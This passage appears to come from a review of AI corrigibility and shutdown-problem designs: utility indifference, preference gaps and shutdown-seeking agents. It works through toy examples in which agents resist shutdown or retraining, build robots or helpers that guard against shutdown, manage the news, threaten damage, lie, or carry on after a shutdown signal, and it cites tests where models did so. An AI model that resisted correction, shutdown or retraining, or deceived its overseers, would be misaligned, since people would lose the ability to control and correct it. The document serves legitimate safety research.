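Conitzer also sets out conditions under which developers would never create a dangerous AI. An AI's abilities are represented as a list of scores. For every dangerous list of scores, there must be a lower one, with every score smaller, such that:

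- an AI with the lower scores, or any higher ones, can break out of the inner sandbox;
- developers at some point try an AI with scores between the two lists, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger;
- that AI immediately breaks out and presses the button;
- developers then stop building stronger AIs.

Suppose each AI has one score for hacking and one for persuasion, and is dangerous if either reaches 7. An AI can escape the inner sandbox if either score is at least 5. Developers first try an AI with scores of 2 and 4, which stays inside and works. The next has scores of 3 and 6, so it gets out and switches itself off. If the developers stop there, they never build the dangerous AI they had planned next, with scores of 4 and 8. But they would build it if they skipped the second AI, or if the sandbox tested only hacking.

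### Restarting with a harder barrier

Conitzer regards these assumptions as strong and uses the proof mainly to show how much could go wrong. The last assumption requires developers to stop just when they have built their most capable AI and it has refused to work. They could instead strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI. In the example, raising the score that opens the sandbox from 5 to 6 and then to 7 would remove the whole safety margin. Companies in an arms race might do this repeatedly, each accepting a little more risk. Conitzer allows for a restart after careful study, but expects that developers would eventually encounter a dangerous ability they had not anticipated. Restarts also give an AI that wants to stay off a reason to stop people from switching it on again.

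The AI may also behave differently from what its stated goals suggest. If earlier training taught it to complete every objective, it might delay shutting down until it had done its secondary task as well as possible, perhaps by making major changes in the world. An AI that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar AIs will do might help others shut down before shutting itself down, because it would expect them to do the same for it. Conitzer suggests giving it the goal of shutting down without help from other AIs, which might be enough in this case.

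People could come to depend on an AI that stays in its inner sandbox for years and then finds a way out. To make this less likely, Conitzer recommends puzzles where "either you get it right away or you never will". The AI might also waste time trying to escape. Conitzer thinks this is manageable, because developers can make giving up and working the better option for the AI after a short while.

Conitzer presents the shutdown goal as a failsafe that developers can add to other safety measures. But nobody can prove that adding it does no harm, since an AI that shut itself down might have turned out to be good.

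### Paying neither to cause nor to prevent a press

The preference-gap agent in the table doesn't seek shutdown, since provoking people makes it one paperclip worse off in both the short run and the long run. Thornley calls the general condition Seeking Shutdown is Costly (SeSIC), which is ReSIC with "seeking" in place of "resisting". He expects SeSIC to hold almost always, for the same reason as ReSIC. When it holds, a neutral agent that also satisfies Maximality never seeks shutdown.

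An agent can still get itself shut down without seeking shutdown. In Thornley's example, an agent earns money for its user and can work or steal. Working earns $1 today and leaves a 1% chance of shutdown before tomorrow, while stealing earns $2 and raises that chance to 99%. If the agent is still running tomorrow, it earns another $100 either way. A preference-gap agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down before tomorrow. A shutdown-seeking agent would also steal, but because stealing would almost certainly get it shut down.

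Thornley supposes that people shut the preference-gap agent down and retrain it to care about avoiding illegal actions, which lowers the value of stealing today from 2 to 0. Working is then better at both lengths, so the agent works. The same change would not affect an agent that cared only about shutdown, since stealing would still be its best way to get shut down. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that a shutdown-seeking agent may also resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal.

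Goldstein and Robinson prefer their design to utility indifference because they think developers could train such an agent with an ordinary reward, without balancing two goals exactly. This is less of an advantage over preference gaps, which Thornley and colleagues have already trained into simple agents by reinforcement learning. Neither Goldstein and Robinson nor Conitzer reports any experiments.

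### When each design fails more safely

Suppose developers release an agent that is more capable than they realise and has bad goals for its work. An agent with preference gaps leaves the shutdown button alone but keeps pursuing those goals until somebody notices and presses the button. A shutdown-seeking agent that can easily press the button switches itself off before anybody notices a problem. Shutdown-seeking therefore fails more safely in this case, provided that the agent has learned the right goal and pressing the button is its easiest way to get shut down.

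Suppose the agent can hurt people but can't reach its shutdown button. The shutdown-seeking agent has a reason to hurt them until they press it, even if this ruins its work. The preference-gap agent might still harm people if doing so served its work goals, but it has no reason to add harm just to be shut down. The preference-gap agent therefore fails more safely whenever an agent gains the ability to do harm before the ability to shut itself down harmlessly. Developers would have to be very good at anticipating dangerous abilities to be confident that the ability to shut down harmlessly would always come first.

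Designers can't combine Conitzer's failsafe with a preference-gap agent, because an agent whose primary goal is to shut down prefers short trajectories to long ones, which violates POST. But designers could use the two designs at different stages, with shutdown-seeking agents for sandbox tests and preference-gap agents for release.

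## Committing in advance to resist or seek shutdown depending on the news

An agent that leaves its shutdown button alone now may still *manage the news*, which means arranging in advance to resist shutdown after good news or to seek it after bad news. For example, it could build a machine that guards the button if its work goes well, or one that presses the button if its work goes badly. Utility-indifferent agents and preference-gap agents both have a reason to do this, even though neither gives anything up merely to make a button press more or less likely.

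The reason is how they judge their prospects. Both consider how well they would do if they stayed on, regardless of how likely that is, and a preference-gap agent also considers how well it would do if it shut down early. An agent that shuts down whenever its prospects are bad improves its average result in the cases where it stays on, because the bad cases no longer count towards that average. Similarly, a school can raise the average mark in its top class by moving the weakest pupil to the class below, although nobody has learned anything. If that pupil is better than the lower class's average, the lower average rises too.

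### An arm that presses the button after tails

Soares and colleagues describe this problem in their own version of utility indifference. Their agent is about to see a coin toss. If nobody presses its shutdown button, heads is worth 10 to it and tails is worth 0. It can just watch the toss, or it can first build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

The correcting term makes the agent rank these actions by the normal utility it expects if the button stays unpressed. If it only watches, that utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so that utility is 10 and the agent builds the arm. Suppose that shutting down after a press is worth 1 before the correction. With the arm, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9. The agent then gets 10 from its work after heads and 1 + 9 = 10 from shutting down after tails, so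 it expects 10 overall even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

An agent like this will take gambles with very poor odds. Suppose it can find 10 facts for certain or take a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding 1,000, which yields 1 fact on average. If it also builds an arm that presses the button whenever the gamble fails, it values the gamble at 1,000 facts. Even if the arm fails one time in a hundred, the agent still values the gamble at about 91 facts. So it takes the gamble and almost always ends up switched off with no facts.

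The agent also has a reason to remove anything that would press its button after good news. If an arm is set to press the button after heads, an unpressed button means tails. Leaving the arm in place is then worth 0 and removing it is worth 5. Soares and colleagues warn that this could be disastrous outside a toy example. If people would shut the agent down whenever it got what it considered very good news, it would have a reason to change those people. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit in advance to destructive acts after any disappointing result, so that somebody would press the button.

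### Calculating the correction after the toss

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to the advice of evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory in 1981 for promoting "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but leave the details to future work. The agent would ask what would happen if something kept the button unpressed however the coin landed, instead of treating an unpressed button as evidence about the coin.

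In the coin example, this change isn't enough by itself. Before the toss, an agent with the arm would expect 5 if something held the button unpressed, so the correction would raise its utility after tails to 5. It would get 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5, and would still build the arm. The correction also has to take account of how the coin landed. The agent then gets 0 after tails, as it would have without a press, so it gains nothing from the arm and won't build it if that takes even slight effort. Holtman's agent at the car factory calculates its correcting term at the moment of the press, so the term includes news that has already arrived.

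### A robot that resists shutdown after tails

Thornley uses a similar case to show that preference-gap agents manage the news too. An agent earns $1 for its user at each of the first two timesteps and sees a coin toss at the first. After heads, it runs for a third timestep but earns nothing more. After tails, which is the good news, there is an 80% chance that people shut it down before the third timestep and a 20% chance that it keeps running and earns $3. The agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails. This lowers the chance of shutdown after tails to 20% and raises the chance of earning the $3 to 80%.

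| Coin | Length of run | Total earned | Probability without the robot | Probability with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | long | $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails | short | $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tails | long | $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A short run is worth $2 with or without the robot. The average value of a long run is

(0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 2.50 without the robot, and

(0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 ≈ 3.33 with it.

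If the robot is free, building it is just as good at the shorter length and better at the longer one, so Neutrality requires the agent to build it. The robot increases the share of long runs that earn $5 from one in six to four in nine, without raising the earnings of any long run.

Thorstad criticises preference-gap agents for ignoring their influence over how long they run. The agent here does ignore how much more likely the robot makes a long run, but it still arranges resistance because it considers how the robot changes what a long run is worth on average.

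Thornley points out that managing the news doesn't depend on evidential decision theory, because the agent need not treat its own choices as evidence. The average changes because the robot really would keep the agent running after tails. The agent also can't adopt the repair that works for utility indifference, which is to compare its options separately for heads and for tails. The robot would then make no difference to the value of either length, so the agent would be indifferent to having the robot for free, whereas Neutrality requires it to prefer having the robot.

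### Why the agent must commit before the toss

Thornley expects managing the news to cause little trouble in practice, partly because the agent must commit before the news arrives. Suppose the agent has built no robot and the coin has landed tails. It can now resist shutdown only by giving up the $1 it would earn at the second timestep. The table shows the money the agent has yet to earn.

| | Probability of a long run | Short run | Long run |
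|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.2 | $1 | $4 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.8 | $0 | $3 |

Allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, so the agent allows it. It would do the same if the third timestep paid $3 million, because all the long runs still possible are good and resisting can't improve their average. So before the toss the agent wants shutdown to be resisted after tails, but once it has seen tails it no longer does. It needs the robot to carry out a plan it would otherwise abandon.

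How much this protects people depends on how easily agents can bind themselves. A robot takes some effort to build, but an agent that writes and runs code might only need to schedule a script that locks people out after a certain result.

### How much the agent will pay for the robot

Thornley also argues that commitments use up resources the agent could otherwise spend on its goals. In a more realistic version of the example, the robot costs $1 at the first timestep. If a dollar counts equally in short and long runs, Neutrality+ adds the value of a short run to the average value of a long one.

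| Option | Short run | Long run | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| Free robot | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Robot for 40 cents | 1.60 | 2.93 | 4.53 |
| Robot for $1 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

The agent won't build the robot for $1, but it will for 40 cents. The robot raises the average payoff of a long run by about 83 cents, and the agent counts its price twice, once for each run length. The agent therefore builds it at any price below about 42 cents.

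This limit rises with the stakes. If the third timestep paid $8 after tails instead of $3, the agent would spend up to about $1.11, so it would build the $1 robot. By contrast, once the coin has landed, any loss deters the agent from resisting, however much it could earn. Thornley recognises that any cost stops Neutrality from requiring the commitment, but only a large enough cost makes Neutrality+ rule it out. People who rely on the cost of commitment to prevent it therefore need some idea of how much the agent could gain.

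### Building the robot openly or in secret

When a commitment is worth making, a neutral agent makes it in the cheapest way it can, which Thornley expects to be easy to notice. Suppose the agent can build the robot secretly for $1, with a 1% chance that people shut the agent down at once, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99% chance. If it isn't shut down at once, the open method leaves it 50 cents better off at both remaining lengths. It therefore prefers the open method, although people will almost certainly shut it down before it can use the robot. At these prices, Neutrality+ would make the agent prefer having no robot. If the open method cost 20 cents and the secret one 40 cents, it would build the robot openly.

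In discussion of an earlier version of Thornley's proposal, a critic objected that choosing this way means taking absurd situations seriously, such as people leaving the agent running despite outrageous behaviour. In the open-robot example, the agent gives full weight to the 1% of cases in which it builds the robot and people don't shut it down at once. The critic also expected that tricking people or hiding things from them would often be a good option for the agent, given shutdown at some particular time.

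Secrecy can be worth paying for if people respond to the robot by doing something other than shutting the agent down. Suppose they would dismantle an open robot and leave the agent running. An open robot for 10 cents would then have a sum of 4.30, compared with 4.50 for no robot and 4.73 for a secret robot at 30 cents, so the agent would build the robot in secret. The agent ignores the risk of being shut down but cares about losing the robot. Confiscating robots could therefore teach such agents to hide them, whereas shutting the agents down would not.

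### Committing to shut down after bad news

Finally, Thornley argues that if agents can make commitments easily and secretly, the most likely commitment is fairly benign. They will arrange to shut themselves down immediately after any news except the very best, and will then gain little by also arranging to resist shutdown after the best news.

The coin example supports this. Suppose the agent can build a device that shuts it down after heads, before the third timestep, and works 99% of the time. A short run is worth $2 after either result, so moving the heads runs there doesn't lower the average. The few heads runs that remain among the long ones hardly matter, and the average long run is now worth

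(0.005 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.105 ≈ 4.86.

The sum is 6.86, compared with 5.33 for the free robot. If the agent already has this device, adding the robot raises the average long run to only about 4.96, so the robot is worth building only if it costs less than about 5 cents.

However, the agent would give up the whole dollar it earns at the first timestep to have this shutdown device, but not to have the robot. The user loses that dollar and gains nothing, because the agent would have earned nothing more after heads. In other cases, the user loses more from the shutdown itself. If the third timestep paid $2 after heads, a free device would raise the agent's sum from 6.17 to 6.95 but lower the user's expected earnings from $3.30 to $2.31. An agent that shuts down after all but the very best news may be safe, but it won't be very useful.

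The agent will also be safe only if it has a harmless way to shut down. If the easiest way to get its button pressed is to do damage, a preference-gap agent has the same reason as Soares and colleagues' agent to commit to doing damage after bad news. The usual argument that such agents won't seek shutdown doesn't apply here, because seeking shutdown improves the average long run. A shutdown button the agent can easily reach, like the one Conitzer puts between two sandboxes, would make this commitment much less dangerous.

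### Resolute choice without a robot

An agent that sticks to its plans can bind itself without a robot. Resolute choice, which Thornley relies on to protect agents from money pumps, therefore also lets them manage the news.

Suppose a resolute agent can plan, before the toss, to resist after tails by giving up some money at the second timestep. It will lose this money only if the coin lands tails. All short runs follow tails, so the average short run falls by the full amount. Only four in nine long runs follow tails, so the average long run falls by four-ninths of it. Let *r* be the amount in dollars. Under Neutrality+, the agent adopts the plan if

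(2 − *r*) + (3.33 − 0.44*r*) > 4.50,

which is true when *r* is below about 58 cents. After tails, the agent then resists as planned, whereas an agent that decided only after the toss wouldn't give up a cent to resist. The limit is higher than the 42 cents for a robot because the agent has to pay for the robot even if the coin lands heads.

Designers might avoid this problem by not training agents to be resolute. The agents would then lose money to some money pumps, but designers might accept that in return for safety. Petersen's rule would also avoid the problem, because after tails the agent ranks allowing shutdown above resisting. Either way, designers would have to check what the agent had learned, since training it to finish long tasks might also teach it to stick to its plans in general.

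### A shutdown-seeking agent in the same case

An agent whose only goal is to be shut down, as Goldstein and Robinson propose, has no reason to build a robot that resists shutdown. It cares about its overall chance of shutting down, so it gains nothing by arranging what it earns in each case. Given the choice, it would build an arm that pressed the button whether the coin landed heads or tails.

The table shows the most each kind of agent would spend, before Thornley's coin toss, on the robot or on the device that shuts it down 99% of the time after heads. The utility-indifferent agent considers only the average long run, so it counts its spending once, while the preference-gap agent counts its spending at both run lengths.

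| Agent | Robot that resists after tails | Device that shuts down after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected dollars | $0.90 | nothing |
| Utility-indifferent, with a correction that ignores the toss | $0.83 | $2.36 |
| Utility-indifferent, with a correction that includes the toss | nothing | nothing |
| Preference-gap, under Neutrality+ | $0.42 | $1.18 |
| Shutdown-seeking | nothing | any amount |

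A weaker desire for shutdown would give a different result. Suppose an agent maximises expected dollars but values an early shutdown as much as an extra $1. It would rather shut down after heads, when there is nothing left to earn, and stay on after tails to earn the $3. It would spend up to 60 cents on the robot. This agent isn't managing the news, because it still wants to stay on after seeing tails. To remove its interest in the robot, designers would have to make early shutdown worth at least as much as the best result the agent could get by staying on. Conitzer avoids setting this value by making shutdown the primary goal and helpfulness a secondary one.

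A shutdown-seeking agent may still prepare for the bad news that its attempt to shut down has failed. Conitzer warns that before shutting down, it might make major changes in the world so that its backup plans would work, or create other powerful AI systems to make sure it really had shut down. It could also threaten to do damage unless people press its shutdown button, and people are more likely to believe the threat if the agent has already committed to it by arranging for the damage to happen automatically. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, but cutting the agent's computing power wouldn't stop damage that no longer depends on the agent.

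## Repair, successors, modification and honesty: the wider corrigibility tests

A shutdown button can't stop damage that continues without the agent, and an agent that leaves its button alone can still deceive people, build other agents or let its safety equipment fall apart. Soares and colleagues wanted more from a safe agent. They call an agent corrigible if it passes at least four tests:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
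2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agents it creates must also be corrigible.

The formal model in "Corrigibility" covers only part of the paper's list of requirements. In the model, the agent has to shut down when the button is pressed, neither prevent nor cause a press, build only agents that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise do its work. The model leaves out repair, and honesty about anything except the button. Soares et al. study shutdown as a small model of correction in general and don't expect anyone to fit real agents with literal buttons. Thornley's three conditions leave out the same things, and also the requirement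 on new agents. Thorstad sets aside deception, repair and the preservation of safety measures.

### Why Thornley and Hudson aim at less

Thornley adopts Hudson's reasons for the narrower target, from the post *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024). Hudson argues that not resisting shutdown or modification is the only part of corrigibility that is "anti-natural", meaning that a ranking of end results can't straightforwardly capture it. Designers can write the other properties into the agent's goal. For example, the goal can rank building an incorrigible AI very low, along with other disasters such as launching a nuclear war or removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. Hudson treats avoiding these disasters as part of safe exploration, the problem of making an agent favour actions that have little impact and that people can reverse. Hudson also includes avoiding manipulation of the programmers,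 because the effects of manipulation would be drastic and permanent.

A commenter asked how anyone could tell from the physical state of the universe in 100 years whether somebody was manipulated in 2032. Hudson conceded that nobody yet has the tools to restrict an AI to reversible, low-impact actions. So even if an agent passed the narrow test, nobody could rely on it to pass the others until safe exploration was solved.

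Soares and colleagues warned against adding penalties for deception, for blocking the button or for building agents without buttons. An agent that still has a reason to deceive its programmers will look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover, and they think code that runs such a search is dangerous even if the search fails. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Their warning concerns agents that want to avoid modification. Hudson would remove that motive before adding to the agent's goal. This answers much of the warning, but an agent may also deceive people to get its work done.

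### Repairing a broken button

Suppose a neutral paperclip agent notices that its shutdown button has broken. People might find the fault themselves, so there is still a 0.1 chance that they shut the agent down before the second timestep. Repairing the button would raise that chance to 0.9, but it takes effort that the agent could have used to make one more paperclip.

| | Leave it broken | Repair it |
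|---|---|---|
| Probability of the short trajectory | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Paperclips in the short trajectory | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of the long trajectory | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips in the long trajectory | 3 | 2 |

Leaving the button broken yields one more paperclip at both lengths (1 rather than 0, and 3 rather than 2), so Neutrality requires the agent to leave it broken. The numbers were the same for the agent that could provoke people into pressing its button. In both cases, the agent would be giving up a paperclip to make early shutdown more likely. So the condition that keeps a neutral agent from provoking people also keeps it from repairing the button.

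The agent could pass the test just by telling the programmers that the button is faulty, which takes much less effort than repairing it. But if writing the message would lose the agent even a hundredth of a paperclip, it won't write it, and if it would lose nothing, it will choose at random whether to send it. The agent might give up paperclips to repair the button if people would press a working button only after bad news, since that would raise the average value of its long runs. Otherwise people have to look for faults themselves. At least the agent has no reason to give up any paperclips to break a working button.

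A utility-indifferent agent ranks the two options by what it expects if nobody presses the button, 3 against 2, so it doesn't repair the button either. A shutdown-seeking agent does repair it, because it wants to be shut down, which is also why it provokes people. But it has a reason to repair only equipment that helps it shut down. It would rather have other safety measures broken, such as the safe or sandbox that developers put between it and its button.

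Thornley claims that preference-gap agents have an advantage over utility-indifferent ones. Utility-indifferent agents plan as if no shutdown command will come, so they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to one. As the repair example shows, a preference-gap agent has no incentive to keep the commands getting through either, but it can prepare for those that do. Suppose an agent operates a crane and can give up 0.1 units of utility to fit a brake that lowers the load gently if the shutdown signal arrives during the job. Without the brake, a shutdown would wreck 5 units of work. If a unit counts equally in short and long runs, a preference-gap agent weighs the 5 units the brake would save if shutdown comes against the 0.1 it would waste otherwise, and fits the brake. A utility-indifferent agent considers only the case without a shutdown, so it doesn't fit the brake.

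Thornley's claim is therefore right for agents that care how well their shutdown goes. But an agent that cares only about paperclips might want its machines to keep running after it has shut down, and POST allows that preference too.

Designers could make a working button part of the agent's goal, as Hudson's argument suggests. If the preference-gap agent values a working button at 1.5 paperclips at either length, repairing it yields 1.5 rather than 1 in the short run and 3.5 rather than 3 in the long one, so the agent repairs it. Any value above the one paperclip that the repair uses up would be enough. An agent that maximised expected paperclips would have to value the button at more than 2.6, because it would also lose from the greater chance of shutdown. Setting the value without limit would be a mistake, because, as Soares and colleagues point out, an agent required to preserve its shutdown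 behaviour "at all costs" might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### A factory on top of the button

An agent can also disable its shutdown button by accident. In Thornley's example, *Paperclip Factory*, a neutral agent builds its factory in the most convenient place, which is on top of the only button that shuts it down. Blocking the button takes no extra resources, so the agent has no reason to build elsewhere. Thornley replies that the agent would have left it alone if the button had been anywhere else. People can therefore set up several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is extremely unlikely to block them all by chance.

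This remedy depends on people maintaining the channels. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each year of accidentally disabling each of five channels, independently of the others. If people repair every fault by the end of the year, the chance that the agent disables all five in the same year at least once in a decade is about one in 10,000. Without repairs, the chance that all five are disabled by the end of the decade is about 12%. A neutral agent won't make the repairs, and it certainly won't move a finished factory. Large projects also make independence harder to arrange, because an agent that takes over a site's power supply or network could block several channels at once.

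A utility-indifferent agent would build in the same place. Hudson acknowledges that a corrigible agent may block shutdown as an unintended side effect, and suggests adding incentives to act cautiously. A shutdown-seeking agent already has a reason to keep the button clear.

### Copies, helpers and ready-made agents

An agent with a large job may create other agents to share it, and those agents might resist shutdown. Thornley expects copying to prevent much of this, because an agent can copy itself as easily as copying a long list of numbers, and its copies will be neutral too. To make a capable agent that isn't neutral, it would probably have to set up a training process, and it would then have its own alignment problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. Thornley also thinks people could watch for agents creating non-neutral agents much more easily than they could watch for every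 kind of shutdown resistance.

However, an agent with web access doesn't have to train a helper. It could start a ready-made agent from another developer, or write an ordinary program to control its machinery. These helpers may not be neutral, and they may use fewer resources than a copy of the agent.

POST concerns only the agent's own shutdown, so even copies of the agent can cause problems. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so that the agent can still protect itself in other ways. In one example, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road immediately, with a 50% chance of being wrecked, or wait one timestep for the road to clear. The shutdown signal will arrive at timestep 5 either way. Crossing immediately is worth 4 if the robot survives and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 2, while waiting is worth 3. Since both options have the same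 trajectory-length, a neutral robot chooses the one with the higher average and waits.

By the same reasoning, the agent treats the loss of a helper as damage. Suppose a helper makes 10 paperclips if people let it run and 4 if they shut it down, and each is equally likely. An obedient helper yields 7 paperclips on average. The agent can instead give up one paperclip to build a helper that nobody can shut down, which yields a net 9. This is better however long the agent itself runs, so Neutrality requires it to build the helper that resists. Similarly, each copy of a neutral agent is neutral about its own shutdown, but if it counts the paperclips that the other copies make, it has a reason to protect those copies from shutdown.

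Developers could remove this reason by using one shutdown signal for the whole group. But they could not then switch off a single misbehaving helper while the rest kept working, and shutting down the group would still depend on every helper responding to the signal.

Soares and colleagues find a different fault in utility-indifferent agents. Their example is an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery halt after a button press takes extra work, which lowers the agent's normal utility by 0.1. If the agent skips this work, the machinery keeps running after a press, an outcome with a shutdown utility of −100.

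| | Normal utility without a press | Shutdown utility after a press | Correcting term | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery halts | 9.9 | 1 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Machinery carries on | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The correcting term compensates the agent for the whole disaster, so the agent saves the 0.1. A larger penalty would make no difference, because the correcting term would grow by the same amount. Soares and colleagues think this fault is harder to fix than managing the news, since this kind of compensation is central to the method. They add that Armstrong's version avoids the fault but still leads agents to take bad gambles. According to *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares did this work, had the most trouble designing a single agent that responds to the button, leaves it alone and builds only agents that do the same.

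Hudson has since proposed a way for an agent to pass corrigibility on to the agents it creates. The agent first gets the power to refuse updates to every agent it creates, as well as to itself, so it assumes in its forecasts that nobody will shut its helpers down. In the paperclip example, an obedient helper is then worth 10 and a resistant one only 9. Hudson then adds a penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible, which is larger than the whole range of total rewards the agent could otherwise expect, so no advantage can outweigh it. Hudson proves that corrigibility then passes to each new generation, given a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents, but nobody has a complete list. Hudson suggests that developers could for now include any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal, but this would miss a helper that somebody else had already trained.

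Nayebi's design with five ranked scores also covers agents that create others, with a similar limit on the probability of failure.

### Changing the agent without shutting it down

Developers may want to correct an agent's goal as well as stop it. Hudson lists three reasons: the developers may have specified the goal wrongly, the agent may have learned it wrongly, or people may have changed their minds. Hudson treats updates and shutdowns as interchangeable, since updating an agent's goal is much like shutting it down and replacing it with another agent. For a preference-gap agent the two are quite different, because an update alone doesn't end the trajectory.

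Suppose developers plan to retrain a running paperclip-making agent to make staples, without sending the shutdown signal. The agent expects to make 10 paperclips if left unchanged and 4 if retrained, and blocking the retraining would take effort that could have made one paperclip. However long the agent runs, blocking yields 9 paperclips rather than 4, so Neutrality requires the agent to block the retraining.

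Thornley's plan is to shut agents down first and retrain them afterwards. Developers would then have to get POST right on the first critical try, but could retry the rest of the agent's goal as often as they liked. The plan works best if the agent cares only about what happens before it shuts down. An agent that also cared about paperclips made after shutdown would prefer to stay unchanged, and might leave a backup of itself before the shutdown signal came.

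Designers could also extend the preference gaps to cover updates. Thornley mentions Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' suggestion that conditions like POST could be useful wherever an agent should have preferences within each context but not between contexts. If designers grouped trajectories by when people update the agent as well as by when they shut it down, the agent would not give anything up merely to avoid an update.

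Utility indifference doesn't need this extension because its correcting terms can already cover changes of goal, as in the examples of the wristband robot and the car factory. A shutdown-seeking agent has little reason to mind changes to its work, but it may resist having its shutdown goal removed.

Making an agent uncertain about its goal is not enough to make it accept every correction. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. In the comments on *Simplifying Corrigibility*, one reader argued that an agent trying to discover what people want would treat a shutdown order as useful information about its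 mistakes. Hudson replied that this works only if the true goal is already among those the agent is considering. If it isn't, every goal the agent is considering gives it a reason to prevent the true one from being added.

### Deception that has nothing to do with shutdown

A neutral agent won't give anything up to deceive people if all it would gain is a longer run, but it may still lie for other gains. If a false claim to a customer earns $2 and an honest one earns $1, whatever the length of the run, the agent makes the false claim. As with the robot it might build to resist shutdown, it will make an effort to hide the lie only from people who would respond with something other than shutdown, such as a customer who would demand the money back. Once developers discovered the lie, they could retrain the agent to care about honesty, as Thornley proposes for an agent that steals.

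Nayebi criticises utility indifference for failing to ensure honesty. The correcting term compensates the agent for a button press but does not stop it from lying whenever lying serves its normal task. A shutdown-seeking agent has an extra motive to deceive, and might invent faults in itself to persuade people to press the button.

Honesty also affects how well shutdown works, because people need to know what an agent is doing to decide when to stop it. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, defines a variant of corrigibility in which the agent follows a person's instructions without inappropriately influencing that person. Hudson summarises the requirements as shutting down on request, keeping people informed enough to make the request when it would help, and ensuring that the shutdown does no harm. Hudson's transformation handles the first and leaves the last two to the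 agent's original goal. A preference-gap agent would also need those two requirements in its goal, since sending people reports takes effort that it could spend making paperclips.

### Whether the agent obeys the signal

A preference-gap agent shuts down after a button press because Thornley's set-up stipulates that the signal shuts it down immediately. Hudson argues that once people have set up a channel for shutdown, an agent that doesn't resist will obey. That is right if the signal cuts the power or ends the program. But if the agent receives a message and has to stop itself, it can carry on, as some models did in tests by Biyani and colleagues.

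POST doesn't prevent an agent from carrying on after it receives the shutdown signal, whichever way we measure trajectory-length. If a trajectory ends when the agent receives the signal, carrying on doesn't make it longer, so an agent that values later paperclips can prefer to carry on. If the trajectory ends only when the agent actually stops, then stopping and carrying on give trajectories of different lengths, and the agent has no preference between them. Neutrality would then stop it from giving anything up to carry on, but it may not have to give anything up to ignore the signal.

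The second way of measuring length also leads to Hudson's criticism that such agents treat a very small chance of persisting through a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Neutrality+ does ignore how small that chance is. An agent that knew a command was coming might therefore start a project it would almost certainly never finish and leave a mess instead of tidying up, though it wouldn't be resisting shutdown.

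The other two designs derive obedience from the agent's goal. After a press, the agent described by Soares and colleagues does whatever the shutdown utility function ranks highest, and writing that function is the hard part. An agent putting up a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of its machinery at once. If it had to take down everything it had built, parts of the agent would stay active for hours or days. *What's hard about the shutdown problem* also treats a press as a switch to a second goal, which would presumably include shutting down the AI's tools and any agents it had created. Designers could give a preference-gap agent instructions like these, but POST doesn't supply them.

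The table compares the basic designs, without honesty or a working button added to the agent's goal. Asterisks mark entries inferred from how the design works.

| Test | Utility indifference | Preference gaps | Shutdown-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down when people press the button | Yes: after a press, only the shutdown utility function affects its choice | Assumed: the signal itself stops the agent | Yes: shutdown is its goal |
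| Leaves the decision to press to people | Mostly: it pays nothing just to change the chance of a press, but it may manage the news | Mostly: any loss at each length deters it from resisting, but it may manage the news | No: it wants a press and may provoke one |
| Accepts modification | Yes, if a correcting term covers the change | Only if people shut it down first*: otherwise a change can make every length worse | Partly: it has little reason to mind changes to its work*, but may resist losing its shutdown goal |
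| Is honest with people | No: its normal task may reward lying | No*: a lie can pay at every length | No: lying may get it shut down sooner |
| Repairs a broken button | No: it plans as if nobody will press it | No*: repair uses resources and gains nothing at any length | Yes*, but it has a reason to break the barriers in front of the button* |
| Builds only agents that people can shut down | No: the correcting term compensates it for machines that carry on | Not reliably: copies are neutral, but it may protect them or build helpers that resist* | Not reliably*: it may want a guard that stops people from restarting it |

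## Whether the difficulty is solved or moved

Relying on preference gaps moves the difficulty. Designers have to make an agent choose at random between runs of different lengths and refuse to give anything up for a better chance of a longer run. They no longer have to make it want what people want, or make it dislike every way of tampering with its shutdown button. This is progress if designers can meet the new requirement more easily than the old one, or at least check more easily whether they have met it.

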